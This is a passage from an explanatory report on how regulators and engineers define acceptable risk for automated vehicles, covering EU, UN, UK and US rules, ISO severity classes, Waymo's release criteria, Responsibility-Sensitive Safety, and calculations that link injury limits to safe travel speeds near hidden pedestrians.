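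### Safer than the average driver

In 2017 the German government's ethics commission on automated driving concluded that authorities should license these systems only if they promise to reduce harm compared with human driving. It called this a *positive balance of risks*, and engineers now usually call it a positive risk balance:

**expected harm per km, automated < expected harm per km, human drivers in similar conditions**

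Any vehicle that truly meets this condition reduces harm when it replaces a human driver. A stricter condition would keep some people in more dangerous cars for longer.

EU law contains a version of this test. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of driverless vehicles, defines unreasonable risk as an overall risk to occupants and other road users that is higher than with a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. A driverless vehicle exactly as safe as a manually driven one would therefore pass.

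The problem with using the average driver as a benchmark is that the average includes drunk, exhausted and reckless drivers. Papadimitriou estimates that alcohol plays a part in about a quarter of fatal crashes in Europe. If sober drivers cover nearly all the distance and have the other three-quarters of the fatal crashes, a vehicle 20% safer than average still has more fatal crashes per kilometre than they do (80 against roughly 75, where the average is 100). Someone who switched to it from a taxi with a sober driver would be at slightly higher risk. The EU's phrase "comparable services" helps because it suggests taxis and buses as the benchmark for a driverless taxi.

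The average also includes old cars. A new automated car has better airbags and a stronger structure than most cars in the benchmark, so its occupants would suffer fewer serious injuries even if the software drove no better than a person.

### As safe as a careful and competent driver

Comparing an automated vehicle with a careful driver avoids giving it credit merely because it cannot be drunk. But nobody keeps crash statistics for careful drivers, so developers usually have to model how one would perform.

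UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane-keeping systems. *EU 2022/1426 & interpretation document and transition to large series* (2024), a presentation by DG GROW, the European Commission's industry department, describes these systems as working on motorways with a driver who is present but not engaged. The systems may not cause any collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable. To decide what is preventable, the regulation's guidance models a driver who takes 0.4 seconds to recognise that another car is cutting in and 0.75 seconds more to start braking, then builds up to a deceleration of 0.774 g over 0.6 seconds.

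The EU regulation for driverless vehicles uses a similar calculation but expects faster reactions. If v is the closing speed in metres per second, the vehicle must avoid a car or cyclist that cuts in, or a pedestrian who starts to cross, whenever the time left before contact is more than

**ρ + τ ÷ 2 + v ÷ (2 × β)**

Here ρ is the time before the brakes begin to act (0.1 seconds), τ is the time they take to reach full force (0.3 seconds), and β is the full deceleration (6 m/s²). The formula counts half of τ as lost time because the brakes average about half their full force while it builds up. At a closing speed of 50 km/h the formula gives 1.4 seconds. The careful driver in the lane-keeping guidance would need about 2.4 seconds, so in this respect the EU requires an automated vehicle to perform better than that driver. The duty applies only if the other road user was visible for at least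 0.72 seconds before cutting in.

The formula's threshold rises with the vehicle's own speed, a weakness that *On Assumptions with Respect to Occlusions in Urban Environments* (Graubohm, Salem and colleagues, 2023) points out. If a pedestrian steps out 1.3 seconds ahead, a vehicle travelling at 40 km/h must avoid the collision, because its threshold is 1.18 seconds. At 60 km/h the threshold is 1.64 seconds, so a vehicle at that speed is not required to avoid the collision. The regulation also requires "safe speeds" and anticipation of hidden pedestrians, but gives no figure for either.

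Other parts of the regulation deal with pedestrians more strictly. At up to 60 km/h, a driverless vehicle must avoid anyone in plain view who crosses at no more than 5 km/h. If something hides the pedestrian, the vehicle must slow by at least 20 km/h before impact. Slowing from 50 to 30 km/h cuts the pedestrian's risk of serious injury by about two-thirds. But Graubohm and colleagues doubt that any vehicle can always slow this much, since a pedestrian may appear too close for the brakes to act before impact.

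Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government may authorise a vehicle only if it can travel autonomously, legally and safely, where "safely" means to an acceptably safe standard. A *Statement of Safety Principles* must guide that judgement. The Act requires the principles to aim for authorised vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and for their use to make British roads safer than they would otherwise be. The second aim is a form of positive risk balance, so a vehicle that drove carefully but made traffic as a whole more dangerous would not meet it. The Act sets no numerical limit. The Department for Transport called for evidence on the principles in June 2025, when it planned to have the whole Act in operation in the second half of 2027.

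The newest rules to use this test are global. In January 2026, a UN working party approved a draft requiring systems to be free of unreasonable safety risk and to perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026). The UN's forum of vehicle regulators adopted the rules in June, and UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that they keep the comparison with a competent driver.

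Manufacturers can largely decide how to meet this standard. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises proposed UN guidance that treats the careful driver as a general concept. Companies may model a reference driver, use data on real drivers or define good behaviour directly, but they must explain their choice. The guidance does not presume that any of these approaches is better.

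This freedom could matter a good deal. Suppose one company's careful driver reacts in 0.75 seconds and another's in 1.5 seconds. If both brake at 7 m/s² from 50 km/h, they stop in 24 and 35 metres. A collision with a pedestrian who steps out 30 metres ahead is then preventable only by the first company's standard. Models of this kind also tend to start when the danger appears and take the car's speed as given, although much of careful driving is slowing down before anything has happened.

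### A fixed rate of deaths

A fixed limit avoids arguments about who the benchmark driver is. A footnote in the EU regulation suggests an "indicative" limit of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one death in ten million hours. Authorities and manufacturers could consider this limit when a system enters the market, and manufacturers may use other measures if they can show no unreasonable risk compared with similar services. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended the regulation in March but left the footnote unchanged.

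A limit of one death per ten million hours equals 2 deaths per billion km for a vehicle that averages 50 km/h. US roads had about 8 deaths per billion km in 2023, by NHTSA's count. A city vehicle that averages 25 km/h would be allowed 4 deaths per billion km under the same limit. An hourly limit therefore permits more deaths on a given trip if the vehicle takes longer, so it is awkward to compare with the usual road statistics, which are per distance travelled.

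A fixed rate is useful because anyone can calculate how many deaths it permits. If 1,500 vehicles each run for 3,000 hours a year, the rate permits an average of 0.45 deaths a year, or about one every two years. With so few permitted deaths, a fleet this small could not demonstrate compliance from its own death record.

A limit on deaths also leaves serious injuries uncontrolled. By the Waymo researchers' formulas, a pedestrian hit at 50 km/h is about five times as likely to suffer an injury of AIS 3 or higher as to die, and a pedestrian hit at 30 km/h about nine times as likely. If two fleets hit only pedestrians, one at each speed, and both just met the limit on deaths, the slower fleet would cause nearly twice as many serious injuries. It would have to hit far more people to do so, and the limit on deaths would not prevent that. The regulation does not stop a manufacturer from adding a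 limit on MAIS3+ injuries per hour, which would be more informative for vehicles in city traffic.

### No unreasonable risk

The UN's global rules require manufacturers to submit a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is free of unreasonable risk. The rules set no numerical limit on acceptable risk. According to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's account of the January draft, the manufacturer must describe the operating conditions, identify hazards, show how it has reduced them, and support its claims with simulation, track tests and driving on public roads. It must also run an audited safety management system, monitor vehicles in service and report safety problems to the authorities.

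A safety case can address dangers that crash records would not reveal in time, such as a software update that fails in snow. It also suits vehicles as different as a motorway lorry and a campus shuttle. However, there is no agreed level at which risk becomes "unreasonable". The draft requires a system to try to reduce the severity of a collision it cannot avoid, but sets no limit on the severity or frequency of injuries. Two companies could each present a coherent case while accepting different levels of risk, and an assessor would have little basis for rejecting either.

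The instructions for assessors also need work. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists papers from the groups now implementing the rules. In one from September, British officials identified requirements with no provision for assessing them, and assessments with no matching requirement. A European Commission paper examines measures that could reveal danger before anyone is hurt. In a US dataset of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, the distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving fairly well, scoring 0.883 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This score only reflects how well a measure detects crashes, so a measure could score well without distinguishing a bump from a fatal impact.

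The global rules exist in two versions because they fall under two treaties. UN Regulation 185 is for countries that approve vehicles before sale, and Global Technical Regulation 26 is also open to countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. Regulation 185 cannot take effect before late January 2027, because the UN secretary-general received it on 28 July and countries have six months to object, according to a treaty notice (United Nations, 2026). UN News had expected the rules to enter into force about a month after their adoption. Global Technical Regulation 26 has no force in a country until that country writes it into its own law.

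The United States probably won't adopt the draft UN regulation. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), which requested public comments on the draft, says a country may decline to adopt it if it notifies the UN of its reasons. Sidley considers adoption in US law very unlikely, partly because federal vehicle standards must be specific and objective, and safety cases are not.

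### American rules

No federal rule states how safely an automated vehicle must drive. NHTSA's main power is to order a recall when it finds a safety defect. The underlying statute defines vehicle safety as protection against unreasonable risk of accidents and of death or injury in an accident. That definition covers both crash frequency and severity but sets no threshold for either.

NHTSA is also revising its voluntary guidance, which may include chapters on safety cases and crashworthiness, and will take comments until July 2027. NHTSA's *Incident Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* (2026) proposes to extend, with changes, the agency's requirement that companies report crashes. These reports let the agency look for problems, but they do not set a level of acceptable risk. The SELF DRIVE Act, introduced in Congress in February, would expand NHTSA's authority and replace state rules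 with a federal framework.

The states decide who may operate automated vehicles. California's 2018 deployment rules required a manufacturer to certify that it had tested its vehicles and was satisfied that they were safe for public roads. A 2025 Texas law requires companies to obtain state authorisation for driverless commercial service and to declare, among other things, that their vehicles can obey traffic law and stop safely if the system fails. In both states, the company judges whether its vehicles are safe, and the state can withdraw permission later.

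The table sets out the main rules as they stood in early December 2026.

| Rule | Main test | Numerical limit on harm | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 157 (lane keeping) | No foreseeable, preventable collisions; model of a careful driver | None | In force |
| UN Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26 | No unreasonable risk; at least as good as a careful driver | None | Adopted; Regulation 185 not yet in force |
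| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | No more risk than comparable manual driving | 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, indicative | In force |
| Britain's Automated Vehicles Act | At least as safe as careful drivers; safer roads overall | None | Passed in 2024 |
| US federal law | No unreasonable risk, enforced after sale | None | In force |

The EU rule covers automated parking and vehicles that operate in defined areas or on fixed routes. Under the scheme in force since 2022, manufacturers may register at most 1,500 vehicles of each type per year, though the Commission is lifting that limit for parking systems. The March amendment limits parking systems to 30 km/h and requires them to avoid all collisions with anyone or anything that crosses the vehicle's path, which is feasible only because the speeds are so low.

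### How engineers grade severity

Under ISO 26262, the international standard for faults in vehicle electronics, engineers assign each hazard to one of four severity classes. An annex suggests how to relate these classes to the Abbreviated Injury Scale.

| Class | Typical outcome | Suggested threshold |
|---|---|---|
| S0 | No injuries | At most a 10% risk of any injury |
| S1 | Light or moderate injuries | More than a 10% risk of AIS 1 or higher |
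| S2 | Severe injuries, survival probable | More than a 10% risk of AIS 3 or higher |
| S3 | Life-threatening or fatal injuries | More than a 10% risk of AIS 5 or higher |

S2 therefore begins at the same 10% risk that most research on safe speeds uses, and an injury risk curve can convert that risk to a delta-v. Waymo's TARGET thresholds are closing speeds, which are twice the delta-v for two cars of equal weight. Halving them puts the start of S2 at a delta-v of about 50 km/h in a frontal collision, 37 km/h in a near-side collision and 63 km/h in a rear-end collision. For pedestrians, most of the German estimates put it at an impact speed of 25 to 34 km/h.

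Severity is one of three ratings. *Exposure* runs from E1, for situations that hardly ever arise, to E4, for those that make up more than 10% of driving time. *Controllability* runs from C1, where at least 99% of people could avoid the harm, to C3, where fewer than 90% could. The sum of the three class numbers determines how rigorously engineers must develop the part. A total of 10 requires level D, the strictest; 9 requires C, 8 requires B and 7 requires A. Lower totals need only normal quality control.

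Suppose a fault stops a driverless vehicle from braking for pedestrians, on streets where it meets them all the time (E4) and they can rarely get out of the way (C3). At 10 km/h, the Waymo researchers' formula gives a 3% risk of an injury of AIS 3 or higher, so the hazard is S1 and the brakes need level B. At 40 km/h the risk is 21%, so the hazard is S2 and the brakes need level C. At 60 km/h the risk of death is about 14%, and if deaths stand in for injuries of AIS 5 or higher, the hazard is S3 and the brakes need level D. A developer can therefore meet the standard either by building a more reliable system or by making the vehicle drive more slowly.

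Many failures of automated driving involve no fault, as when a working camera misses a person in dark clothes. A second standard, ISO 21448, covers these cases. Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023), in *STEAM & MoSAFE*, explain that it uses the same three ratings. If a hazard cannot cause injury, or people can easily control it, the risk counts as reasonable. Otherwise developers must find the causes, estimate how likely they are and compare the remaining risk with their own acceptance criterion. They point out that the pattern of errors matters as much as their number. If a detector misses an obstacle in one camera frame, the vehicle can still brake harder later, but if it misses the obstacle in every frame, the vehicle will hit it. Czarnecki and Kuwajima also find that the standard gives little detailed guidance on assessing severity.

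The classes are too coarse for a safety target. Hitting a pedestrian is rated S2 at both 30 and 50 km/h, although serious injury is about three times as likely at the higher speed. Each rating also covers only one of a car's thousands of hazards. Engineers can use the ratings to see which parts need the most care, but they can't add them up to get an expected number of injuries per kilometre.

### Waymo's release criteria

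Waymo has published more than most companies about how it decides whether new software may drive without anyone behind the wheel. In *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020), Schwall and colleagues used the ISO classes to grade 47 collisions and other contacts. Eighteen actually happened, and the other 29 were simulations of what would have happened if a safety driver had not taken over.

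*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (2025), by Favarò and colleagues, sets out twelve criteria for approving a release. Some concern hardware faults, cybersecurity and Waymo's ability to manage risk in its fleet. Others concern the driving itself, including obedience to traffic rules, behaviour around pedestrians and cyclists, and the predicted collision rate. Waymo breaks this rate down by injury potential and compares it with human benchmarks. Assessing high-severity collisions separately prevents a large fall in minor collisions from hiding a small rise in dangerous ones.

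Another criterion compares the software's response to sudden conflicts with that of a model driver who is unimpaired and always watching the danger. Scanlon and colleagues (2022) simulated how both would have handled fatal crashes from around Chandler, Arizona, in which another road user had started the conflict. The model driver prevented 62.5% of the crashes and reduced the risk of serious injury by 84%. Waymo's system prevented 75% and reduced the risk by 93%.

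In both cases injury risk fell further than the number of crashes, because the remaining collisions were slower. With the model driver, 37.5% of the crashes remained but only 16% of the injury risk, so the remaining crashes were, on average, less than half as dangerous as the original ones. The study was small, and Waymo's own researchers did it. But it applies the careful-driver test to injuries as well as collisions, which neither the UN nor the EU requires.

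Waymo does not publish the numerical thresholds for its criteria, so outsiders can check what kinds of risk the company considers but not how much of each it accepts.

### How much safer is enough?

Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, an American research institute, made the best-known case for early deployment in *The Enemy of Good* (2017). They simulated road deaths over several decades under hundreds of combinations of assumptions about how fast automated vehicles would spread and improve. They compared allowing the vehicles into service once they were 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. Early deployment saved more lives in nearly every case over the first 15 years, and waiting never saved noticeably more over the longer term. In some cases, early deployment saved hundreds of thousands more lives.

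Suppose 1,000 people a year die on a road network, and automated vehicles take over a tenth of the driving. If they are 10% safer than human drivers, they save 10 lives a year, so waiting ten years for a better vehicle would result in 100 avoidable deaths. The number is higher if the vehicles would have improved during those ten years, especially if they learn from driving on real roads.

Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, has raised several objections to this reasoning, some with the law professor William Widen. The calculation assumes that the vehicle is known to be 10% safer, but nobody knows this at launch. Deaths are so rare that the evidence takes years to build up, and a vehicle that looks 10% safer may turn out to be more dangerous. Koopman also argues that a good average does not excuse behaviour that would be negligent in a human driver. A court does not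 acquit a driver who runs a red light and kills someone just because that driver has saved other lives.

The history of Cruise, a driverless taxi company owned mostly by General Motors, supports part of this argument. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her too, stopped, and then pulled over with her underneath, dragging her about 6 metres. California suspended the company's permits that month, and General Motors stopped funding the service at the end of 2024. Comparisons with the average driver did little to protect the company. Kalra and Groves's model does not directly account for a collapse like this, in which one early failure ends a company's contribution to later safety.

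Surveys suggest that the public wants a much larger margin than 10%. Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?*, asked people in China what risk they would accept from human-driven and self-driving vehicles. For respondents to tolerate them, self-driving vehicles had to be four to five times as safe as human drivers. Vehicle B, which is 2.5 times as safe when measured by serious injuries, would not meet that standard. One explanation, from Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021), is that most people think they drive better than average, so a car that beats the average still seems to them less safe than their own driving.

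These answers are a poor basis for a legal limit, because people asked about abstract risks tend to request very low ones and do not have to weigh them against the injuries that continue while automated vehicles are delayed. Kalra and Groves are right that delay leads to more deaths, but only if the vehicles are actually safer than human drivers. This suggests that the required safety margin should depend on the amount of evidence. When a vehicle has driven few kilometres, the best estimate of its risk should be well below that of human drivers, so that it is probably safer even if the estimate is off. The margin can shrink as evidence accumulates.

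### Crashes that other drivers cause

Some developers define safety in terms of responsibility for crashes. A driver waiting at a red light can do little about a car that runs into the back of theirs, and it seems unfair to count such a crash against an automated vehicle. The UN draft requires only that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision". The best-known definition based on responsibility is Mobileye's *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, a set of formal rules for distances and right of way. Graubohm and colleagues object that its main purpose is to rule out blame, which is different from showing that the remaining risk is reasonable.

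Counting only an automated vehicle's at-fault crashes can badly distort a comparison with human drivers. Suppose human drivers are involved in 100 crashes and are at fault in 50, while an automated fleet driving the same distance is involved in 60 and is at fault in 10. The fleet has 40% fewer crashes in total and 80% fewer at-fault crashes. If the operator compares the fleet's 10 at-fault crashes with all 100 human crashes, it can claim a 90% reduction.

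The total is the better basis for an injury target. Good drivers prevent many crashes that would have been someone else's fault, for example by waiting when another car looks likely to run a red light. A vehicle that brakes abruptly for shadows may also provoke rear-end crashes for which the law blames the driver behind. The Cruise crash began with a human driver's error, but Cruise was still responsible for the dragging. Fault is useful for working out what to fix, and a regulator can ask for both figures.

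### Who bears the remaining risk

An average can fall while one group's risk rises. In this invented example, a driverless taxi replaces human driving over the same distance.

| Expected serious injuries | Human drivers | Automated vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| People in vehicles | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| Pedestrians and cyclists | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Total | 2.0 | 1.4 |

The total falls by 30%, so the vehicle has a positive risk balance, but serious injuries to pedestrians and cyclists rise by 60%. This could happen if the vehicle protects its passengers well and avoids other cars but is slow to detect people on foot. The EU defines unreasonable risk in terms of the *overall* risk to occupants and other road users, so on a literal reading this vehicle would pass. The same regulation forbids manufacturers to give people outside the vehicle less priority for protection than people inside it, but that rule governs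 how the system behaves in an emergency and does not require separate injury rates.

Koopman and Widen regard this kind of transfer as a reason not to rely on a net reduction alone. The pedestrians, unlike the passengers, neither chose the ride nor gain from it. This counts against the objection that 0.6 fewer people are seriously injured and that blocking the vehicle would harm its passengers to protect others. Rizzi and colleagues make the same argument about speed limits in towns.

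A separate risk limit for each group would solve the problem in principle but would be hard to apply. The more groups a regulator checks, the more likely it is that one will look worse by chance, and a small fleet may injure no cyclists for years whatever its true risk. A workable start would be two limits, one for people inside vehicles and one for people outside them. The limit for people outside would also restrict speed much more than an overall limit does, because pedestrians can be seriously injured by impacts that a belted passenger in the same car would hardly notice.

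## Turning an injury limit into a driving speed

A developer has to work out what a limit on injuries to people outside the vehicle means on a particular street before the limit can affect how the vehicle drives. To do this, the developer calculates backward from the injury to the travel speed.

### From tolerated risk to travel speed

Suppose a pedestrian steps out 15 metres ahead of an automated vehicle. The developer first chooses how much risk of serious injury to tolerate if the vehicle hits someone. Campolettano and colleagues estimated that the risk reaches 10%, the usual limit, at an impact speed of 34 km/h.

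The rest is braking. For a travel speed v, a response time t, a deceleration a and a pedestrian who appears at a distance d, the earlier braking formula gives the impact speed u:

u² = v² − 2 × a × (d − v × t)

Solving for v gives the highest permissible travel speed:

**v = √(a² × t² + 2 × a × d + u²) − a × t**

If the vehicle must stop before contact, u is zero. With a response time of 0.5 seconds and braking at 7 m/s², the formula gives √(12.25 + 210) − 3.5 = 11.4 m/s, or 41 km/h. If the developer accepts an impact at 34 km/h (9.4 m/s), the driving speed rises to 51 km/h. A human driver who takes 1.5 seconds to respond can stop in time only from 27 km/h or less.

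The table gives the highest travel speed, in km/h, for other distances.

| Pedestrian appears at | Automated vehicle stops | Automated vehicle hits at 34 km/h or less | Human driver stops | Human driver hits at 34 km/h or less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 20 | 35 | 11 | 34 |
| 10 m | 32 | 43 | 19 | 34 |
| 15 m | 41 | 51 | 27 | 35 |
| 30 m | 62 | 70 | 45 | 52 |

A human driver who can see only 5 or 10 metres ahead has no time to brake from 34 km/h, so the impact happens at the full travel speed. A rule that allows impacts at 34 km/h therefore never requires anyone to drive more slowly than that, however short the view. If drivers must instead be able to stop before impact, the permitted speed keeps falling as the view shortens.

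The choice of injury curve matters less than the choice between these two rules. Monfort and Mueller's American curve reaches 10% at 24 km/h instead of 34 km/h. Using it lowers the automated vehicle's travel speed at 15 metres from 51 to 46 km/h, so a 10 km/h difference in impact speed becomes a 5 km/h difference in travel speed.

The assumptions about the vehicle matter more. Graubohm and colleagues, who use the stopping version of the formula, assume a response time of 1 second and braking at 6.5 m/s². They chose the longer time because a vehicle has to classify what it sees and then operate the brakes, and because slowing to a new speed limit takes time. With their values, the vehicle can stop within 15 metres only if it is travelling at 32 km/h or less.

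The driving speed also depends on how injury is defined. In the German curves in *Benefit evaluation of V2X-enhanced braking in view obstructed crossing use cases*, a cyclist hit from the side at 20 km/h has a risk above 20% of dying or needing a hospital stay. This figure is somewhat high because hospital admission is a broader criterion than MAIS3+ and the sample leaves out crashes without injuries. A developer who wanted to keep that risk below 10% would still have to choose a driving speed close to the one that lets the vehicle stop before impact.

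Because a limit on risk per collision ignores how often collisions happen, a developer who starts from an injury rate also has to know how often pedestrians step out:

tolerated risk per encounter = permitted injuries ÷ expected encounters

Suppose the limit is one serious injury of this kind per 100 million km, and a pedestrian steps out about 15 metres ahead once every 5 million km. The fleet would have 20 such encounters for each permitted injury, so the tolerated risk is 5% per encounter. On the Waymo researchers' pedestrian curve, the risk reaches 5% at an impact speed of 18 km/h, for which the formula gives a travel speed of 44 km/h. If pedestrians stepped out twice as often, the tolerated risk would be 2.5%, and the vehicle would have to drive at about the speed from which it can stop in time. These frequencies are invented. Graubohm and colleagues point out that a real estimate would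 require data on how often people emerge from hidden places within the vehicle's operating conditions.

### What a faster response can buy

If a human driver and an automated vehicle are both travelling at 50 km/h when a pedestrian appears 15 metres ahead, the human driver hits the pedestrian at 50 km/h, before braking, and the automated vehicle does so at 32 km/h. By the Waymo researchers' formula, the lower impact speed reduces the pedestrian's risk of serious injury from 35% to 13%.

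A developer could use the same advantage to make the automated vehicle drive faster. At 61 km/h, it would hit this pedestrian at 50 km/h, the same speed as the human driver does, so its passengers would arrive sooner but the pedestrian would be no safer. At 41 km/h, it would avoid the collision.

At other distances, the two impact speeds differ. If the pedestrian appears at 30 metres, the automated vehicle stops from 61 km/h, while the human driver, travelling at 50 km/h, hits the pedestrian at 29 km/h. If the pedestrian appears at 8 metres, neither brakes in time, and the automated vehicle hits at 61 km/h and the human driver at 50 km/h. The faster automated vehicle would therefore have fewer collisions and do better against a target based on crash counts, but some of its remaining collisions would be more violent than a human driver's.

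### Driving past parked cars

On a street lined with parked cars, a pedestrian can remain hidden until the vehicle is far less than 15 metres away. Graubohm and colleagues simulated a vehicle that treats every hidden space large enough for a person as if someone were about to walk out of it. The vehicle calculates where that person would enter its path and limits its speed so that it could stop before reaching that point. The limit applies only while a pedestrian could still step in front of the vehicle before it passes.

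On a street with a 50 km/h limit, the simulated vehicle passed a large motorhome with 1 metre to spare. It had to start slowing about 20 metres before the motorhome, and its calculated speed limit briefly fell below 1 m/s (3.6 km/h). This calculation used fairly ordinary assumptions of a pedestrian walking at 1.6 m/s, a response time of 1 second and firm braking. With a sprinting pedestrian, a very slow response and black ice, the calculated limit fell almost to zero.

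A harder simulation had three motorhomes on a narrow street with a 30 km/h limit, where oncoming traffic left the vehicle only 33 cm of clearance. Under the ordinary assumptions, the vehicle averaged 10 km/h alongside the motorhomes. It covered the whole stretch of about 140 metres in 29 seconds under those assumptions and 76 seconds under the extreme ones, compared with 17 seconds at the speed limit.

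The rule that allows an impact at 34 km/h would not have slowed this vehicle, because the street's limit was already 30 km/h. The two rules therefore lead to very different speeds in the place where a child is most likely to run out unseen. Creeping past every van would hold up traffic, but at the higher speed up to about one in ten of the pedestrians hit could be seriously injured. An intermediate limit of 20 km/h beside the motorhomes would delay the vehicle by a few seconds and, by the Waymo researchers' formula, keep the risk of serious injury in a collision to at most about 6%.

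Human drivers rarely slow to walking pace either. Graubohm and colleagues explain that German law lets drivers trust other people, except children, to follow the traffic rules to some extent. A driver decides how far to rely on this trust on each street, while a developer decides for a whole fleet. Graubohm and colleagues argue that the public, not the developer, should decide which of these collisions a vehicle need not be able to avoid.

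Better sensing or steering can remove some of the conflict. If the vehicle drives farther from parked cars, a pedestrian has farther to walk before reaching its path, which gives the vehicle more time to react. Wide-angle sensors at the front corners can see around a van before the rest of the vehicle reaches it, and a roof sensor can see over low cars. Cities can also keep parked vehicles away from places where people cross.

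Radio messages from other road users or roadside sensors could alert a vehicle to someone it cannot yet detect. The V2X study's system brakes at only 4 m/s² in response, because the messages do not meet the reliability requirements for full braking. One second of braking at that rate before the person comes into view still cuts the vehicle's speed by 14 km/h. A child without a transmitter would benefit only where a roadside sensor could detect them.

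### The assumptions that IEEE 2846 requires

Every speed in these examples depends on an assumption about what the pedestrian might do. IEEE 2846, an engineering standard, requires developers to consider such assumptions explicitly. An overview of the standard (IEEE, 2022) defines "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour as behaviour that is technically possible and has "a credible or measurable rate of occurrence". The standard covers common situations such as following another car, passing a cyclist, meeting a pedestrian who crosses the road, and approaching a junction with a blocked view.

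For each situation, the developer has to set bounds on how other road users move. Depending on the case, these include maximum speed, hardest braking, sharpest turn and response time. At a junction with a blocked view, the bounds also apply to people the vehicle cannot see. IEEE (2026) reports that an amendment published in May adds situations and kinds of road user.

The standard does not supply the values or a pass mark, which leaves developers a lot of room to choose. In the working group's literature review, published speeds for pedestrians at junctions range from an average of 1.5 m/s on a crossing to a maximum of 12.4 m/s for a runner, about the top speed of the fastest sprinters. A developer can follow the standard's framework and still accept a great deal of risk, although the working group called the standard the only one to provide a framework for acceptable risk.

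Measuring real traffic does not settle the values by itself. *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data* (Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal, 2023) took its values from nearly three hours of drone video of a German university campus, with 1,124 vehicles and 7,101 pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable road users. It set each bound at the most extreme value observed. In 328 cases of one vehicle following another, the lead vehicle's hardest braking was 2.0 m/s².

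That is gentle braking, probably because nobody made an emergency stop during those three hours. German rules for automated vehicles assume that the car ahead may brake at up to 10 m/s². A developer who relied on the campus figure would calculate that a vehicle able to brake at 7 m/s² could follow another at 50 km/h with a gap of less than a metre. Serious injuries tend to come from rare behaviour, which a short recording is likely to miss.

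An assumption about how fast pedestrians move can also fail when a child runs out. A vehicle might be travelling at 50 km/h with 3 metres between its path and a row of parked vans. A pedestrian walking out from the vans at 1.6 m/s needs 1.9 seconds to cover that gap, and so can't get in front of the vehicle once it is within 15 metres. A developer who assumes walking speed therefore has no reason to make the vehicle slow down. But a child running at 10 km/h needs only 1.1 seconds. If the child appears when the vehicle is 15 metres away, the vehicle hits the child at about 32 km/h, even if it responds in half a second.

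### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance and automated driving systems, builds its assumptions into formulas. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which defines the smallest safe distance between a car and the one in front as

**d = v₁ × ρ + ½ × g × ρ² + (v₁ + ρ × g)² ÷ (2 × b) − v₂² ÷ (2 × B)**

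Here v₁ is the speed of the car behind, v₂ the speed of the car in front and ρ the response time. The formula assumes the worst case within stated bounds, in which the car in front brakes at its maximum rate B, while the car behind accelerates at its maximum rate g until it responds, and then brakes at a rate of at least b. The first three terms add up to the stopping distance of the car behind, and the last subtracts that of the car in front. If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero.

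For two cars at 50 km/h, with ρ = 0.5 seconds, g = 2 m/s², b = 7 m/s² and B = 8 m/s², the car behind needs 23 metres to stop and the car in front needs 12. The safe distance is therefore 11 metres.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car that follows the rule will never run into the car ahead if the assumptions hold. The proof starts with the car at a safe distance. When the gap shrinks to the minimum, the car must respond and then brake, and the minimum given by the formula leaves enough room for both. Once the gap is safe again, the same reasoning applies the next time it shrinks.

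The proof fails if the car in front brakes harder than B, the assumed maximum. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge this, but say that if B were set very high, the car behind would have to treat every car ahead as if it were standing still, and traffic could not flow. They want regulators to set the values.

The harm caused by a wrong assumption depends on how wrong it is. In the example, if the car in front brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, the car behind hits it at about 21 km/h, which would seldom cause a MAIS3+ injury. If the car in front hits a lorry and stops instantly, the impact is at about 47 km/h. The formula treats both simply as collisions to avoid, because it contains no measure of injury. A developer who wanted to limit injuries would have to add one, for example by choosing a gap that keeps the impact speed tolerable even when B is wrong.

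RSS is harder to apply to hidden pedestrians. Mobileye's *Implementing the RSS Model on NHTSA Pre-Crash Scenarios* considers a child who runs out from behind a parked car at 10 km/h. The vehicle's front camera first detects the child when the child is only 0.3 metres from the vehicle, measured along the road. To be sure of stopping, the vehicle would have to drive at less than 1 m/s, even with 5 metres between it and the parked cars. Mobileye calls this too defensive.

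Part of that result appears to rest on an error. Mobileye says the running child needs about 15 metres to stop, but its stated values (a half-second response, and acceleration and braking of 2 m/s²) give about 5 metres. A vehicle more than about 5 metres from the parked cars would therefore not need to crawl. It would still need to on an ordinary residential street, where the clearance is much smaller.

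Mobileye's solution is a rule that the vehicle is not to blame if it was driving at a reasonable speed, did not accelerate once the pedestrian became visible, braked until the collision, and on average moved more slowly than the pedestrian between the pedestrian becoming visible and the collision. Graubohm and colleagues note that the last condition could require speeds below 10 km/h near parked cars, which Mobileye had rejected as too defensive. A developer can avoid the contradiction by using the rule only to assign blame after a collision, but then it gives no guidance on how fast to drive.

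### Fatal crashes replayed with Waymo's software

Simulations of real crashes can test both a vehicle's speed choice and its response. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2021), in *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes*, started with all 107 fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, from 2008 to 2017. They obtained usable records for 91 and kept 72 after excluding vehicles unlike Waymo's, roads with speed limits above 45 mph (72 km/h) and places without a suitable map.

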